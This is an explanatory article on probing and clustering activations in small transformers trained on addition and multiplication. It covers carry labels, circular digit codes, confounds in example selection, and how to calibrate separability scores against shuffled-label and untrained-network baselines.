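# Probing and clustering activations in transformers trained on arithmetic

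## Digits, carries and activations in a transformer that adds

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It takes a sequence of symbols, turns each one into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a series of layers to predict what comes next. Researchers studying how transformers reach their answers often train a small one on arithmetic, because they can compute the right answer to any question and know in advance which questions are hard. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use the numbers inside a trained network to work out what procedure it follows.

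A common first step is to run many sums through the transformer, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and check whether they are similar for sums that share a feature, such as the same answer digit or a carry in the same column. If they are, the transformer may be splitting addition into steps like the ones children learn at school.

### Column addition and the cascade

A column is one digit place together with the operand digits in that place. Its carry-in is the amount it receives from the column on its right, and its carry-out is the amount it passes to the column on its left. In 347 + 285 = 632, the units column adds 7 and 5 to get 12, so its answer digit is 2 and its carry-out is 1. The tens column adds 4, 8 and the carry-in of 1 to get 13, so its answer digit is 3 and its carry-out is 1. The hundreds column adds 3, 2 and the carry-in of 1 to get 6.

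In that sum, the two digits in each column determine its carry-out. A column whose digits add to 12 always produces a carry, and one whose digits add to 5 never does. The sum 444 + 556 = 1000 is harder. The units add to 10 and send a 1 to the tens, where 4 + 5 makes only 9. The incoming 1 raises this to 10, which sends a carry to the hundreds, where the same thing happens. A carry that travels through columns whose digits sum to 9 is called a cascade. Replacing 556 with 555 changes the answer to 0999, so changing the units digit by one alters every digit of the answer.

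People adding on paper start with the units, but most language models write the leading digit first. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the units produce a carry that passes through the tens and hundreds to give the leading 1, which the model has to output straight after the equals sign. It can start on the carries while it reads the question, but its layers must have resolved all of them by the time it outputs that 1. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model on five-digit addition and found that it did well on most sums but had high error on ones like this.

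### Names for the sub-tasks

To describe the steps, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) numbers the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units, and writes Dₙ and D′ₙ for the two digits in column n.

- **SAₙ**, the local sum digit, is (Dₙ + D′ₙ) mod 10: the last digit of the column's sum, before any carry-in.
- **SCₙ**, the simple carry, is 1 if Dₙ + D′ₙ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.
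- **STₙ** sorts the digit pair into three classes: 0 if the sum is at most 8, 1 if it is at least 10, and U (for uncertain) if it is exactly 9. The units column has no carry-in, so a 9 there counts as 0.
- **SVₙ**, the resolved carry, is the true carry-out of column n, cascades included. It is always 0 or 1.

A rule called TriAdd computes the resolved carry, SV, from the three-way classes, ST. TriAdd(X, Y) equals X when X is 0 or 1, and equals Y when X is U. Then SV₀ = ST₀, SV₁ = TriAdd(ST₁, ST₀), and SV₂ = TriAdd(TriAdd(ST₂, ST₁), ST₀). Each answer digit is (SAₙ + SVₙ₋₁) mod 10, with no carry added in the units column, and the extra leading digit is the SV of the highest column.

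| Sum | Column | Digits | SA | SC | ST | SV | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 347 + 285 | units | 7 + 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | tens | 4 + 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| | hundreds | 3 + 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 444 + 556 | units | 4 + 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | tens | 4 + 5 | 9 | 0 | U | 1 | 0 |
| | hundreds | 4 + 5 | 9 | 0 | U | 1 | 0 |

In the second sum, the hundreds and tens are both U, so TriAdd combines them into U, and the 1 from the units then makes the result 1. This suits a model that reads from left to right, because it can combine the high columns first and leave the result as U until it reads the units. The simple carry does not allow this, because it is 0 for both a sum of 9 and a sum of 3. If each column receives only its neighbour's simple carry, 555 + 446 comes out as 0901 instead of 1001, the error that Quirke and colleagues quote from the one-layer model.

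All of this describes arithmetic. It is the analyst's way of cutting addition up, and a network that adds correctly need not share it. Other analysts have cut it differently:

- Quirke and Barez had separate tasks for making a carry and for making a sum of 9, and said they used the framework "solely for analysis": it played no part in training.
- *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) distinguishes columns that use a carry from columns that use one and also send one on.
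- Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, has four steps: add the digits, check which sums reach 10, determine where a carried one belongs, and add it.

Quirke and colleagues accept that a trained model may use a valid algorithm that no person would write down. Some of their own accurate models compute SC although ST makes it redundant, and others leave it out. They also cite an analysis of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that it combines lookup tables with a rough estimate of the answer's size.

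Multiplication also works column by column, but a column can combine several digit pairs, and the carries are larger than in addition. In 47 × 38, the units column gives 7 × 8 = 56, so the digit is 6 and the carry is 5. The next column adds 4 × 8 and 7 × 3 to get 53, and the carry makes it 58, so the digit is 8 and the carry is again 5. The last column adds that 5 to 4 × 3 to get 17, and the product is 1786. In the four-digit multiplications in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026), the carry into a column reaches 30. A yes-or-no carry label, which is enough for adding two numbers, is therefore far too coarse for multiplication.

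### The parts of a small transformer

Kruthoff's main model adds two numbers whose sum is below 1000. For 347 + 285, the input is 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 8, 5 and then three equals signs, and the model outputs one answer digit at each equals sign. Each symbol is a token, so the input has ten positions, numbered from 0. The vocabulary has twelve tokens (the ten digits, plus and equals).

The model first replaces each token with a vector of 128 numbers, its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running total that every later component reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Two layers follow, each with two attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block.

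Only attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the other positions, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at the receiving position. In 347 + 285, the 7 is at position 2 and the 5 is at position 6, so the model can't add them until a head has brought information about both to the same position.

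An MLP block works on each position separately, and in this model it has 128 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a non-linear function. The block turns the 128 resulting values back into a vector and adds it to the stream. After the second layer, the model converts the vector at each equals sign into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the answer digit.

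An activation is the set of numbers the network computes at one place (a layer, a token position, a component) while it processes one input. For a single sum, the residual stream of this small model holds 10 × 5 × 128 = 6,400 numbers, counting the embedding and the state after each attention step and each MLP block. An analyst usually picks one place and runs many sums. Each sum gives one point in a 128-dimensional space, so a thousand sums give a cloud of a thousand points.

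Kruthoff's main model reads the whole input at once and outputs all three digits together, so it doesn't have to predict the leading digit first. Quirke and colleagues' models generate the answer from left to right, adding each digit to the input before predicting the next. These models have two or three layers, a vocabulary of 14 tokens and about 10 million parameters. They predict each token from the position before it, so the computation for an answer digit happens at least one position to the left of that digit. Quirke and colleagues label locations by token position, layer and head, so P18L0H1 is head 1 in layer 0 at position 18.

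### Digits on a clock face

A network could keep each digit in its own region of activation space, which would give ten separate clusters. It could also use a circular code, which arranges the digits around a circle so that the angle gives the digit. Digit t is then at an angle of 36t degrees. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) writes this position as (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10). Zero is at (1, 0), 5 is opposite at (−1, 0), and 9 and 1 are both next to 0.

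When the ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle, adding a digit is a rotation. The digit 7 is at 252 degrees, and adding 5 rotates it by 180 degrees to 432. That is one full circle plus 72 degrees, the position of 2, which is the local sum digit of 7 + 5. Since 1 + 1 also ends at 72 degrees, the final position doesn't show whether there was a carry, and a network that represents digits this way has to get its carries from somewhere else.

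Circular codes appear in trained models. Levy and Geva trained probes on two general language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A probe is a small model that predicts a label from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. With the clock formula, the probes recovered every digit of a number in just over 90% of cases, compared with at most about 20% in most other number bases. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found a circular layout of digits, clearer in the deeper layers. A carry can also be circular, as in the multiplication models of Satariyan and colleagues, which encode the carry into a column as an angle on a ring at the position that predicts the column's digit.

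Training on addition does not always produce a circle, though. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes two models in which every number from 0 to 999 is a single token. A circular probe on the embeddings identified a number's last digit with 84% accuracy in the model trained on nine-digit addition, but with only 11% accuracy, roughly chance, in the model trained on three-digit addition.

### Grouping examples and grouping neurons

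"Clustering" activations can mean grouping the sums or grouping the neurons. If the activations are in a table with one row for each sum and one column for each neuron, clustering the rows can show, for example, whether sums that need a carry lie closer to each other than to sums that don't. Clustering the columns can show whether some neurons respond mainly to sums with a carry.

Kruthoff analyzed both examples and neurons. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the examples' activations. After the first layer, the examples separated by whether the digits in a column summed to at least 10, and in some columns sums of exactly 9 were also separate. After the second layer's attention step, the examples separated by whether the answer digit needed a carried one. He also compared how strongly each neuron in the final MLP responded to sums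 with and without carries, and identified about 86 neurons this way. Switching them off left the model unable to carry, though it could still do sums without carries.

Neither result implies the other. Examples can separate cleanly by carry even if every neuron contributes a little and none specialises. If a few neurons do specialise in the carry, their effect may be hard to see among the examples when something else, such as the answer digit, accounts for most of the spread. Looking for specialised coordinates makes little sense in the residual stream, where individual coordinates need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

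### Present, used and computed

If sums group by carry at some place in the network, that can mean that the carry is present, used or computed there. It is present if an analyst could work it out from the activation. It is used if the answer depends on it, so that changing the part of the activation that represents it changes the answer as a different carry would. It is computed if a component there produces it from inputs that held only the values needed to calculate it.

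The presence of information in an activation is the easiest thing to establish, but also the least informative. Elhage and colleagues note that once a component has written something into the residual stream, it stays there unless a later layer removes it. A carry from layer 0 may therefore still be readable in layer 1 even if layer 1 does nothing with it, and attention heads can copy it to other positions. The two operands also determine every carry, so a flexible enough probe could compute the carries itself from the digits.

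Levy and Geva found that a probe could read digits from a model's activations about nine times in ten, but editing those digits rarely changed the output as intended. If a digit is represented as an angle, flipping the signs of its two coordinates should turn it by half a circle and add 5, so that 375 becomes 325. They tried this edit in layer 3 of Llama 3 8B on prompts of the form "375 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time, so the circle does affect the output. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the edit's success rate suggests that the model had other copies of the number, or had already moved the information elsewhere before layer 3, and Levy and Geva allow for both.

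Showing that a network uses a value at one position does not show that it computed the value there. In four of their models, Quirke and colleagues traced the resolved carry back to the positions of the last question digits. They describe the equals sign as the position where the model stores the carry after computing it elsewhere.

Satariyan and colleagues found a longer route for the carry in their six-layer multiplication models (layers 0 to 5). They copied an activation from one product's run into another's (activation patching), matching the two as closely as they could on the column's sum before the carry, and counted how often the answer digit changed to fit the new carry. For the fourth column from the right, copying at the position that predicts the digit worked in 84% of cases after layer 4. For the fifth column, copying at the position that predicts the digit had no effect up to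 layer 3 and worked in only 15% of cases after layer 4. Copying at the position that predicts the next digit to the left worked in 36 to 39% of cases after layers 2 and 3. They conclude that the model assembles the fifth column's carry at this neighbouring position and then relays it. They add that a low score does not mean the carry is absent, because patching tests whether changing the activation in one place is enough to change the digit. They have not identified the attention heads that relay the carry.

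## Choosing labels, examples and recording sites

Before plotting activations, an analyst has to decide how to label each sum, which sums to run, and where in the network to record. A careless choice can make sums appear to group by carry when the network represents only digits, or it can hide a real grouping.

### Digit labels and carry labels overlap

A column with no carry-in, such as the units, has 100 possible digit pairs, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and 45 of them produce a carry. *On adding a list of numbers (and other one-dependent determinantal processes)* (2009) gives the same 45% for base 10. A local sum digit of 2 can come from any of three pairs that sum to 2 or seven pairs that sum to 12. In general, digit k comes from k + 1 pairs that do not carry and 9 − k pairs that do.

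| Local sum digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a carry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Pairs with a carry | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last digit of a sum partly predicts whether there was a carry. Guessing "carry" for 0 to 3, "no carry" for 5 to 9, and either for 4 is right for 75 of the 100 pairs of single digits, while always guessing "no carry" is right for 55. A plot of activations from a network that represented only the last digit would therefore still look partly sorted by carry. If the network arranges the digits in order around a circle, 0 to 4 fill one half and 5 to 9 the other, so a straight line through the centre also gets 75%.

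Adding one digit to another produces a carry exactly when the resulting digit is smaller than the one you started with, a fact that Diaconis and Fulman (2008) use in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix*. In 7 + 5 = 12, for example, the 2 is smaller than the 7. Low digits are more likely to be smaller than the starting digit, so carries overlap with low results.

Comparing only pairs with the same local sum digit removes this confound. The best digit is 4, because five pairs produce it without a carry (0 + 4 to 4 + 0) and five produce it with one (5 + 9 to 9 + 5). Operand size remains a problem, though. The carrying pairs total 14 and the others total 4, so the digits in the carrying pairs are 5 higher on average. No choice of examples can fix this, because whether a column carries depends on how large its digits are.

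Selecting examples by carry can also create links between operand digits and answer digits that the full sample does not have. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) proves this for addition with uniformly random operands. An operand digit alone gives no information about any answer digit except the leading one, but once the carry-out is known, it does give information about the answer digit in its own column. For instance, if every pair in the units column carries, an answer digit of 8 can only come from 9 + 9.

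### Choosing between carry labels

The simple carry (SC) and the resolved carry (SV) differ only when a column sums to 9 and also receives a carry. This happens in about 5% of columns, so an activation that contained only the simple carry would agree with the resolved carry about 95% of the time. To tell them apart, an analyst has to look at the columns that sum to 9. When Zhao and colleagues tracked how models learn to add four numbers, their main analysis used the local carry, which ignores any carry-in. A further training run with the true carry showed the same order of learning, from the leading digit down.

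The three-way class (ST) puts 45 pairs in class 0, 45 in class 1 and 10 in class U. The ten U pairs are also the only pairs with a local sum digit of 9, so a separate U cluster could just be a cluster for the digit 9. The other two classes give better evidence for a three-way code. If the network uses one, activations for 1 + 2 should lie close to those for 3 + 4, which has a different local sum digit, and apart from those for 4 + 9, which has the same digit, 3.

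Carry-in is a cleaner label because a column's final digit doesn't predict it when the operands are uniformly random. Carry-in depends only on the columns to the right, which are then independent of this one. It raises the local sum digit by one, with 9 becoming 0, so the ten equally likely digits stay equally likely. By Diaconis and Fulman's formula, the chance of a carry-in is 45% for the tens column, 49.5% for the hundreds, and even closer to 50% further left. The final digit does predict carry-out in these columns, with about 75% accuracy against a base rate of roughly 50%.

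Carry-in is independent of the local sum digit and the final digit when each is taken alone, but the two together determine it. For example, if the local sum digit is 2 and the final digit is 3, there was a carry-in. If a network represents both digits at one site, the activations there therefore also determine the carry-in, whether or not the network computes it separately.

The independence of the final digit and the carry-in also fails when the operands are not uniform. Kruthoff's main dataset leaves out sums of 1000 or more, which restricts the digits in the hundreds column. In that column, a final digit of 0 never comes with a carry-in, while a 1 comes with one in 33% of cases and a 9 in 47%.

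### How rare cascades are

A carry starts in the units column of 45% of random sums. It crosses the next column if the digits there sum to 9, which 10 of the 100 pairs do. The chance that a carry starts in the units column and crosses the next three is therefore 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00045, so a sample of 20,000 random sums would contain about nine such sums.

*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that carry cascades of length 4 occur in about 8.3 of every 10,000 random five-digit sums. If the length includes the column where the carry starts, these cascades can begin in the units or the tens, and the calculated rate is about 8.6 in 10,000, which agrees with the reported figure.

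A model can therefore fail on long carry cascades and still score well on random sums, and a plot of random sums will show almost nothing about how the model handles long cascades. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a test set built for this problem, made up of 20-digit sums with at least 500 examples for each maximum cascade length. Models that wrote the units digit first had almost perfect accuracy at every cascade length, but accuracy fell to 80% for models that wrote the leading digit first when the carry ran the whole length of the sum.

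### Balancing, grouping and splitting the examples

One way to get enough cascades is to choose the carry-chain length first. For its training data, *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) drew a length uniformly, from 0 up to the length of the question, and then drew a random sum with a chain of that length. Quirke and colleagues instead altered 60% of their training data to include more edge cases. For cascades, they changed some digits of one operand so that those columns summed to 9. Both methods were used to make training data, but an analyst can build a test sample the same way.

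Balancing can make the labels for the final digit and the carry-in equivalent, although they are independent in random sums. In a column whose digits are forced to sum to 9, the final digit is 0 with a carry-in and 9 without one. The column to the left of the cascade avoids this problem because its digits can stay random. In 2445 + 3555 = 6000, a carry from the units crosses two columns and reaches the thousands, where the digits are 2 and 3. Changing 3555 to 3554 gives 5999 and removes that carry-in without changing the thousands digits. Recounting how often each digit occurs with each carry can reveal this problem in any balanced sample.

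The number of carries is a poor guide to difficulty. Both 999 + 999 and 445 + 555 have three carries, but every column in 999 + 999 produces a carry on its own, while two of the carries in 445 + 555 depend on the column to the right. When Zhao and colleagues tested models trained to add two numbers, accuracy was 99.99% on sums with a carry in every column and 98.03% on sums within 2 of a multiple of 1000. The second group includes 890 + 109 = 999, which has no carries but has digits that add to 9 in every column.

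It makes sense to group examples by where carries start and how far they travel, as Kruthoff does with five carry classes for three-digit sums. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) has separate groups for sums with no carry, one isolated carry, and a carry through every column. It also has a group of "carry distractors", whose digits suggest carries without forming a long chain, and it balances the data for its carry probes by carry count.

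The way examples are grouped can change the shape of a plot even if the network's encoding stays the same. Satariyan and colleagues grouped multiplications by how many columns received a carry and ran a separate principal component analysis on each group. The activations formed short arcs when no columns received a carry and nearly closed rings when seven did. They attribute the difference to the range of carry values in each group, because examples without carries all have the value 0 and occupy one part of the ring.

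The last decision about examples is how to split them. Analysts often fit a probe or a dividing line on some sums and test it on others. If they split the sums at random, the same digit pairs will appear in both sets. Among 1,000 random sums, each of the 100 possible pairs appears in a given column about ten times, so nearly every pair in the test set is also in the fitting set. A flexible probe could memorise which pairs carry and score perfectly without finding anything that carrying pairs have in common.

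Holding out whole digit pairs prevents this. If 7 + 5 is in the test set, the fitting set should contain no sum with 7 + 5 or 5 + 7 in that column, because the network may represent the two in the same way. The held-out pairs should cover a range of local sum digits and include both carrying and non-carrying pairs. For a carry-in label, the held-out pairs should come from the column that produces the carry.

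### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

The output of a single attention head shows what that head adds at a position. Quirke and Barez switched off heads one at a time in their one-layer model by replacing each head's output with its average. On sums without carries, switching off the third head raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) from 0.05 to 3.7, while switching off either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The third head is therefore the natural place to look for the local sum digit.

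A single head may perform only part of a sub-task. In a six-digit model that Quirke and colleagues mapped, two heads jointly compute each local sum digit. Either head's output could form weak clusters even if their combined output separates the digits well, so plotting the sum of their outputs can also be useful.

An MLP neuron can be recorded before or after its non-linear function, and the choice can determine whether clusters appear. Suppose, as an invented example rather than one from a trained model, that a neuron receives the sum of two digits minus 9. Before the non-linearity, the values are evenly spaced from −9 to 9, with no gap between pairs that carry and pairs that don't. ReLU, a common non-linearity, replaces negative values with 0, so all 55 non-carrying pairs end up at 0 and the carrying pairs range from 1 to 9. If a second neuron receives the sum minus 10, subtracting its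 output from the first neuron's gives 0 for every pair that doesn't carry and 1 for every pair that does. An MLP block can therefore turn evenly spaced values into two clusters.

The residual stream is the safest place to check whether a value is present, but it is hard to tell from there which component produced the value, and variation from other sub-tasks can hide a small carry signal. Recording both before and after a component narrows down the source. Quirke and colleagues studied one head whose output could be read as either two classes or three. The MLP after it could have converted either version into the other, and they had no comparable tool for examining the MLP, so they could not tell which version the model used.

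### Which layer and which position

The right label can change from layer to layer. Kruthoff labels activations in the first layer by the column's sum without any carry, and activations in the second by the answer digit. In the multiplication model of Satariyan and colleagues, the activations that predict the fourth digit from the right are ordered by carry-in after layer 3, but grouped by output digit after layer 5, the last layer. Someone who checked only the last layer for a carry could wrongly conclude that the model had never represented one. Digit groups in that layer are also weak evidence about how the model multiplies, because any accurate model needs to separate the digits there to output the right one.

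It is easy to record activations one position too late. When a model writes 347 + 285 = 632 from left to right, it predicts the 3 in 632 at the position that holds the 6. At the next position, the 3 is already part of the input, so activations will group by that digit whatever the model has learned. For this reason, Dalton leaves out probes for an output digit at the position that holds it.

The position that holds the 6 has a milder version of the problem, since its activations reflect the 6 as well as the coming 3. Satariyan and colleagues put a space before each digit, so the model predicts each digit from a position that holds no digit. Their models reached 89% accuracy with the spaces and 1% without. Kruthoff's main model does not have this problem because it never receives its own answer as input.

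Ablation can show which positions are worth plotting. Quirke and Barez found that their one-layer model used nothing it had computed before the equals sign. When they switched off all the heads at the position after the equals sign, 97 answers had only the second digit wrong, and the next most common error pattern occurred seven times. Switching off the heads at each of the other positions likewise mainly affected the digit about to be written.

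The deeper models of Quirke and colleagues start computing the answer earlier. Before the equals sign, a single head or MLP block often contributes to several answer digits, while each position after the equals sign contributes to only one. So it makes sense to colour the same points from the last question digit by the carry of each column in turn.

### What averaging hides

Averaging activations over positions mixes information about different columns. If two positions each represent their own column's carry along the same direction, the average for a sum with one carry falls halfway between those for sums with no carries and sums with two, and it can't show which column had the carry. If the directions are opposite, two carries cancel out and look like none.

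Analyzing each column separately and averaging the scores is better, but it can still mislead. The units column never has a carry-in, so including it adds a meaningless perfect score. The relevant layers can also differ between columns. When Satariyan and colleagues copied activations between multiplications, the effect on the second digit from the right and on the leading digit had levelled off by layer 1. For the five digits between them, it rose only in later layers. Averaging over the columns would suggest a gradual change across layers that no single column shows.

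Activations from separately trained models should not be averaged, because the same coordinate can mean something different in each. The same head number can also correspond to different jobs. Quirke and colleagues found that accurate models performed the same sub-tasks in different heads.

An average score across several models can fail to describe any of them. Kruthoff removed the second-layer head that matters most for deciding where to carry, in six models trained from different starting points. On sums without carries, accuracy on the first answer digit averaged 0.52, but the variation between runs was about 0.38, so some models must have done far better than the average and others far worse. The average alone would suggest that each model was guessing whether to add one.

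## Separability scores and how to calibrate them

It is hard to judge by eye whether activations group by digit or by carry, especially when a plot shows only two of 128 dimensions. A separability score quantifies the grouping by comparing the distance between labelled groups with the spread inside them. Different scores can suggest very different degrees of separation for the same activations, and a score means little until the analyst knows what it would be if the network did not represent the label.

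### A circle with a carry axis

Suppose a network places the ten digits at equal steps around a circle of radius 1 and represents the carry-in on an axis perpendicular to the circle, at +0.2 with a carry and −0.2 without one. Suppose also that the 20 combinations of digit and carry are equally common, which is nearly true of final digits and carry-ins in random sums, and that each has many examples. Without noise, all examples of a combination fall on the same point.

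The circle has a variance of 0.5 along each of its two axes, and the carry adds 0.2² = 0.04 along the third. The carry axis therefore accounts for 0.04 / 1.04 = 3.8% of the variance. Principal component analysis puts the two circle axes first, so a plot of the first two components shows ten dots. In each dot, the examples with a carry lie exactly on top of those without one.

The carry is still easy to read from the activations. Suppose we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every axis and divide the examples at 0 on the third axis. Only about 3 examples in 100,000 fall on the wrong side, because each group's centre is 0.2, or four standard deviations, from the dividing line.

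### Three scores

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed the silhouette score for judging clusters found by an algorithm, but it also works with labels chosen in advance. For each example, a is the average distance to the other examples with the same label. The average distance to the examples of the nearest other label is b. The example's silhouette is then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score is the average of s over all examples. It runs from −1 to 1, and is high when every group is compact and far from its nearest neighbour.

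When we score the circle by digit, every example gets the same score. Of the other examples with the same digit, half are at the same point and half are 0.4 away across the carry gap, so the mean distance to them is a = 0.2. The nearest other digit is one step around the circle, at a distance of 2 sin 18° = 0.618. Half of that digit's examples are at this distance and half are at √(0.618² + 0.4²) = 0.736, so the mean distance to them is b = 0.677. The score is therefore s = (0.677 − 0.2) / 0.677 = 0.70.

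For the carry labels, a is the average distance from a point to the ten points at its own height, counting itself, which is 1.263. Each of the ten points at the other height is √(d² + 0.4²) away, where d is the distance ignoring height, and the average of these distances is b = 1.362. The silhouette is (1.362 − 1.263) / 1.362 = 0.07.

A common rule of thumb calls a silhouette above 0.7 strong, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.25 weak. By this rule, the digits barely count as strong and the carry falls below weak, although a linear boundary separates the carry almost perfectly. The carry scores low because the silhouette uses distance in all dimensions, and most of the distance between two examples here comes from their digits. The scores also depend on the number of examples. With only one per combination, they drop to 0.41 for the digits and −0.03 for the carry, because no example has a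 duplicate at distance 0.

The Fisher ratio compares variances instead of distances. For a single neuron it is

F = Σₖ nₖ(μₖ − μ)² / Σₖ nₖσₖ²

where nₖ is the number of examples with label k, μₖ and σₖ² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation over those examples, and μ is its overall mean. If the third axis were a neuron with the noise above, its ratio by carry would be 0.04 / 0.0025 = 16. By digit it would be 0, since every digit has the same average height. The label accounts for a share F / (1 + F) of the neuron's variance, so a ratio of 16 means 94%.

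A neuron can have a high ratio without separating all the labels. A neuron that followed the first axis of the circle would have a ratio of 0.5 / 0.0025 = 200 by digit, even though 3 and 7 have the same position on that axis, as do 1 and 9.

There are two ways to extend the Fisher ratio to a whole vector. The simpler one replaces the squared differences with squared distances. Without noise, this gives 1 / 0.04 = 25 by digit and 0.04 / 1 = 0.04 by carry. The other finds the direction along which the ratio is highest, as in linear discriminant analysis. With noise, the best direction for the carry is the third axis, where the ratio is again 16. This second method detects a carry signal that the others don't, but with few examples and many dimensions it can also find a direction that separates random labels.

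The centroid-distance ratio divides the average distance between the groups' centres by the average distance of examples from their own centre. In the noiseless example it is 1.403 / 0.2 = 7.0 by digit and 0.4 / 1 = 0.4 by carry. It is quick to compute and easy to explain, but with many labels, two groups could coincide completely and the average distance between centres would hardly change.

### Scaling, dimension and number of labels

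Multiplying every activation by the same constant changes none of these scores, but stretching one axis more than another changes the whole-vector scores. Analysts do this when they standardise each coordinate to a variance of 1. In the example, standardising multiplies the circle's radius by 1.41 and the height of the carry by 5.

| Score, without noise | Digit, original | Carry, original | Digit, standardised | Carry, standardised |
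|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Fisher ratio, whole vector | 25 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Centroid-distance ratio | 7.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The activations contain the same information before and after, but the silhouette score is no longer higher for the digits. Neither version is the correct one, because a small carry signal can matter a lot if later layers amplify it, and large variation can have no effect on the answer.

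Extra dimensions also lower the silhouette. Suppose the example sits in a 128-dimensional residual stream, like the one in Kruthoff's model, and the other 125 axes contain only noise of 0.05 each. Across all 128 axes, the noise moves a typical activation 0.57 from its noiseless position. The silhouette falls below 0.2 by digit and to about 0.03 by carry, although the cut on the carry axis works as well as before. Comparing the silhouette of a single head's output with that of the full stream can therefore mislead.

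Neighbouring labels are usually closer together when there are more of them. If the circle held 100 values instead of ten, adjacent values would be 0.063 apart and the silhouette would be 0.14, even though the angle would still identify each value exactly. The number of labels also changes the Fisher ratio expected by chance. With n examples and K labels unrelated to the activations, the expected ratio is about (K − 1) / (n − K). For 1,000 sums, that is 0.001 with two labels and 0.06 with 55, and for 200 sums with 55 labels it is 0.37.

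### Shuffled labels and confounded labels

The simplest way to find the chance level is to shuffle the labels among the examples, compute the score again, and repeat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the resulting p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of shuffles. The smallest possible value is 1 / (B + 1), or about 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. In the circle example, the whole-vector Fisher ratio of 0.04 by carry looks negligible, but shuffling the labels of 1,000 sums would give about 0.001. The carry is clearly there.

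Beating shuffled labels is easy, however, because any label correlated with something in the activations will score higher than they do. Digit pairs that carry tend to have low local sum digits, and this correlation alone is enough to raise the score. On a unit circle of local sum digits with no carry axis, the mean of the 45 digit pairs that carry is 0.360 from the centre, and the mean of the other 55 is 0.294 from it in the opposite direction. The variance between the groups is 0.45 × 0.360² + 0.55 × 0.294² = 0.106, which leaves 0.894 within them. The Fisher ratio is therefore 0.12, three times that of the real carry axis.

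The analyst should therefore also score the local sum digit, and then score the carry among sums with the same digit. In the first example, the silhouette by carry within a single digit is 1 without noise and about 0.7 with it. In the circle with no carry axis, it would be about 0. The analyst can likewise restrict shuffling of carry labels to sums with the same digit. This keeps the link between digit and carry in the shuffled data, so that link cannot explain a score well above the shuffled scores.

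### Untrained networks

Another comparison keeps the labels but replaces the network with one of the same design and random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes on every layer of a trained BERT model predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

An untrained network's activations still carry information about its input. In an arithmetic model, each digit has its own embedding even before training, so activations at a digit's position group perfectly by that digit. An untrained network can even separate carries. Suppose an attention head adds the embeddings of two digits. Ten random vectors in 128 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so there is a direction along which the embedding of each digit d has projection d. Along that direction,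 the projection of the head's output is the sum of the two digits, and a threshold between 9 and 10 separates the pairs that carry from those that don't. The best-direction Fisher ratio would therefore be very high without any training, while the silhouette would probably be low.

How much of the model to randomise depends on the question. In another test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept a model's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of places named in the text, and the randomised layers still explained about 38%. Only the gain over that baseline can be credited to training in the later layers. For arithmetic, keeping the trained embeddings would show whether a circular layout of digits at the equals sign was already in the embeddings or formed in later layers.

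### Intervals over training runs

A separability score computed from thousands of sums can be precise for one network without being a reliable estimate for another trained the same way. Resampling the sums measures only the uncertainty in that one network's score. To measure how scores vary between networks, the analyst has to train several from different random starting points and treat each as a single observation.

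Suppose five networks have carry silhouettes of 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.12. The mean is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.038, which gives a standard error of 0.017. With five networks, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 0.02 to 0.12. The interval would stay about that wide even with a million sums per network. Because different heads can handle the same sub-task in different networks, the analyst should also choose the recording site by the same rule in each network, for example the layer with the highest score on a separate set of sums.

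### Searching many neurons, and circular selection

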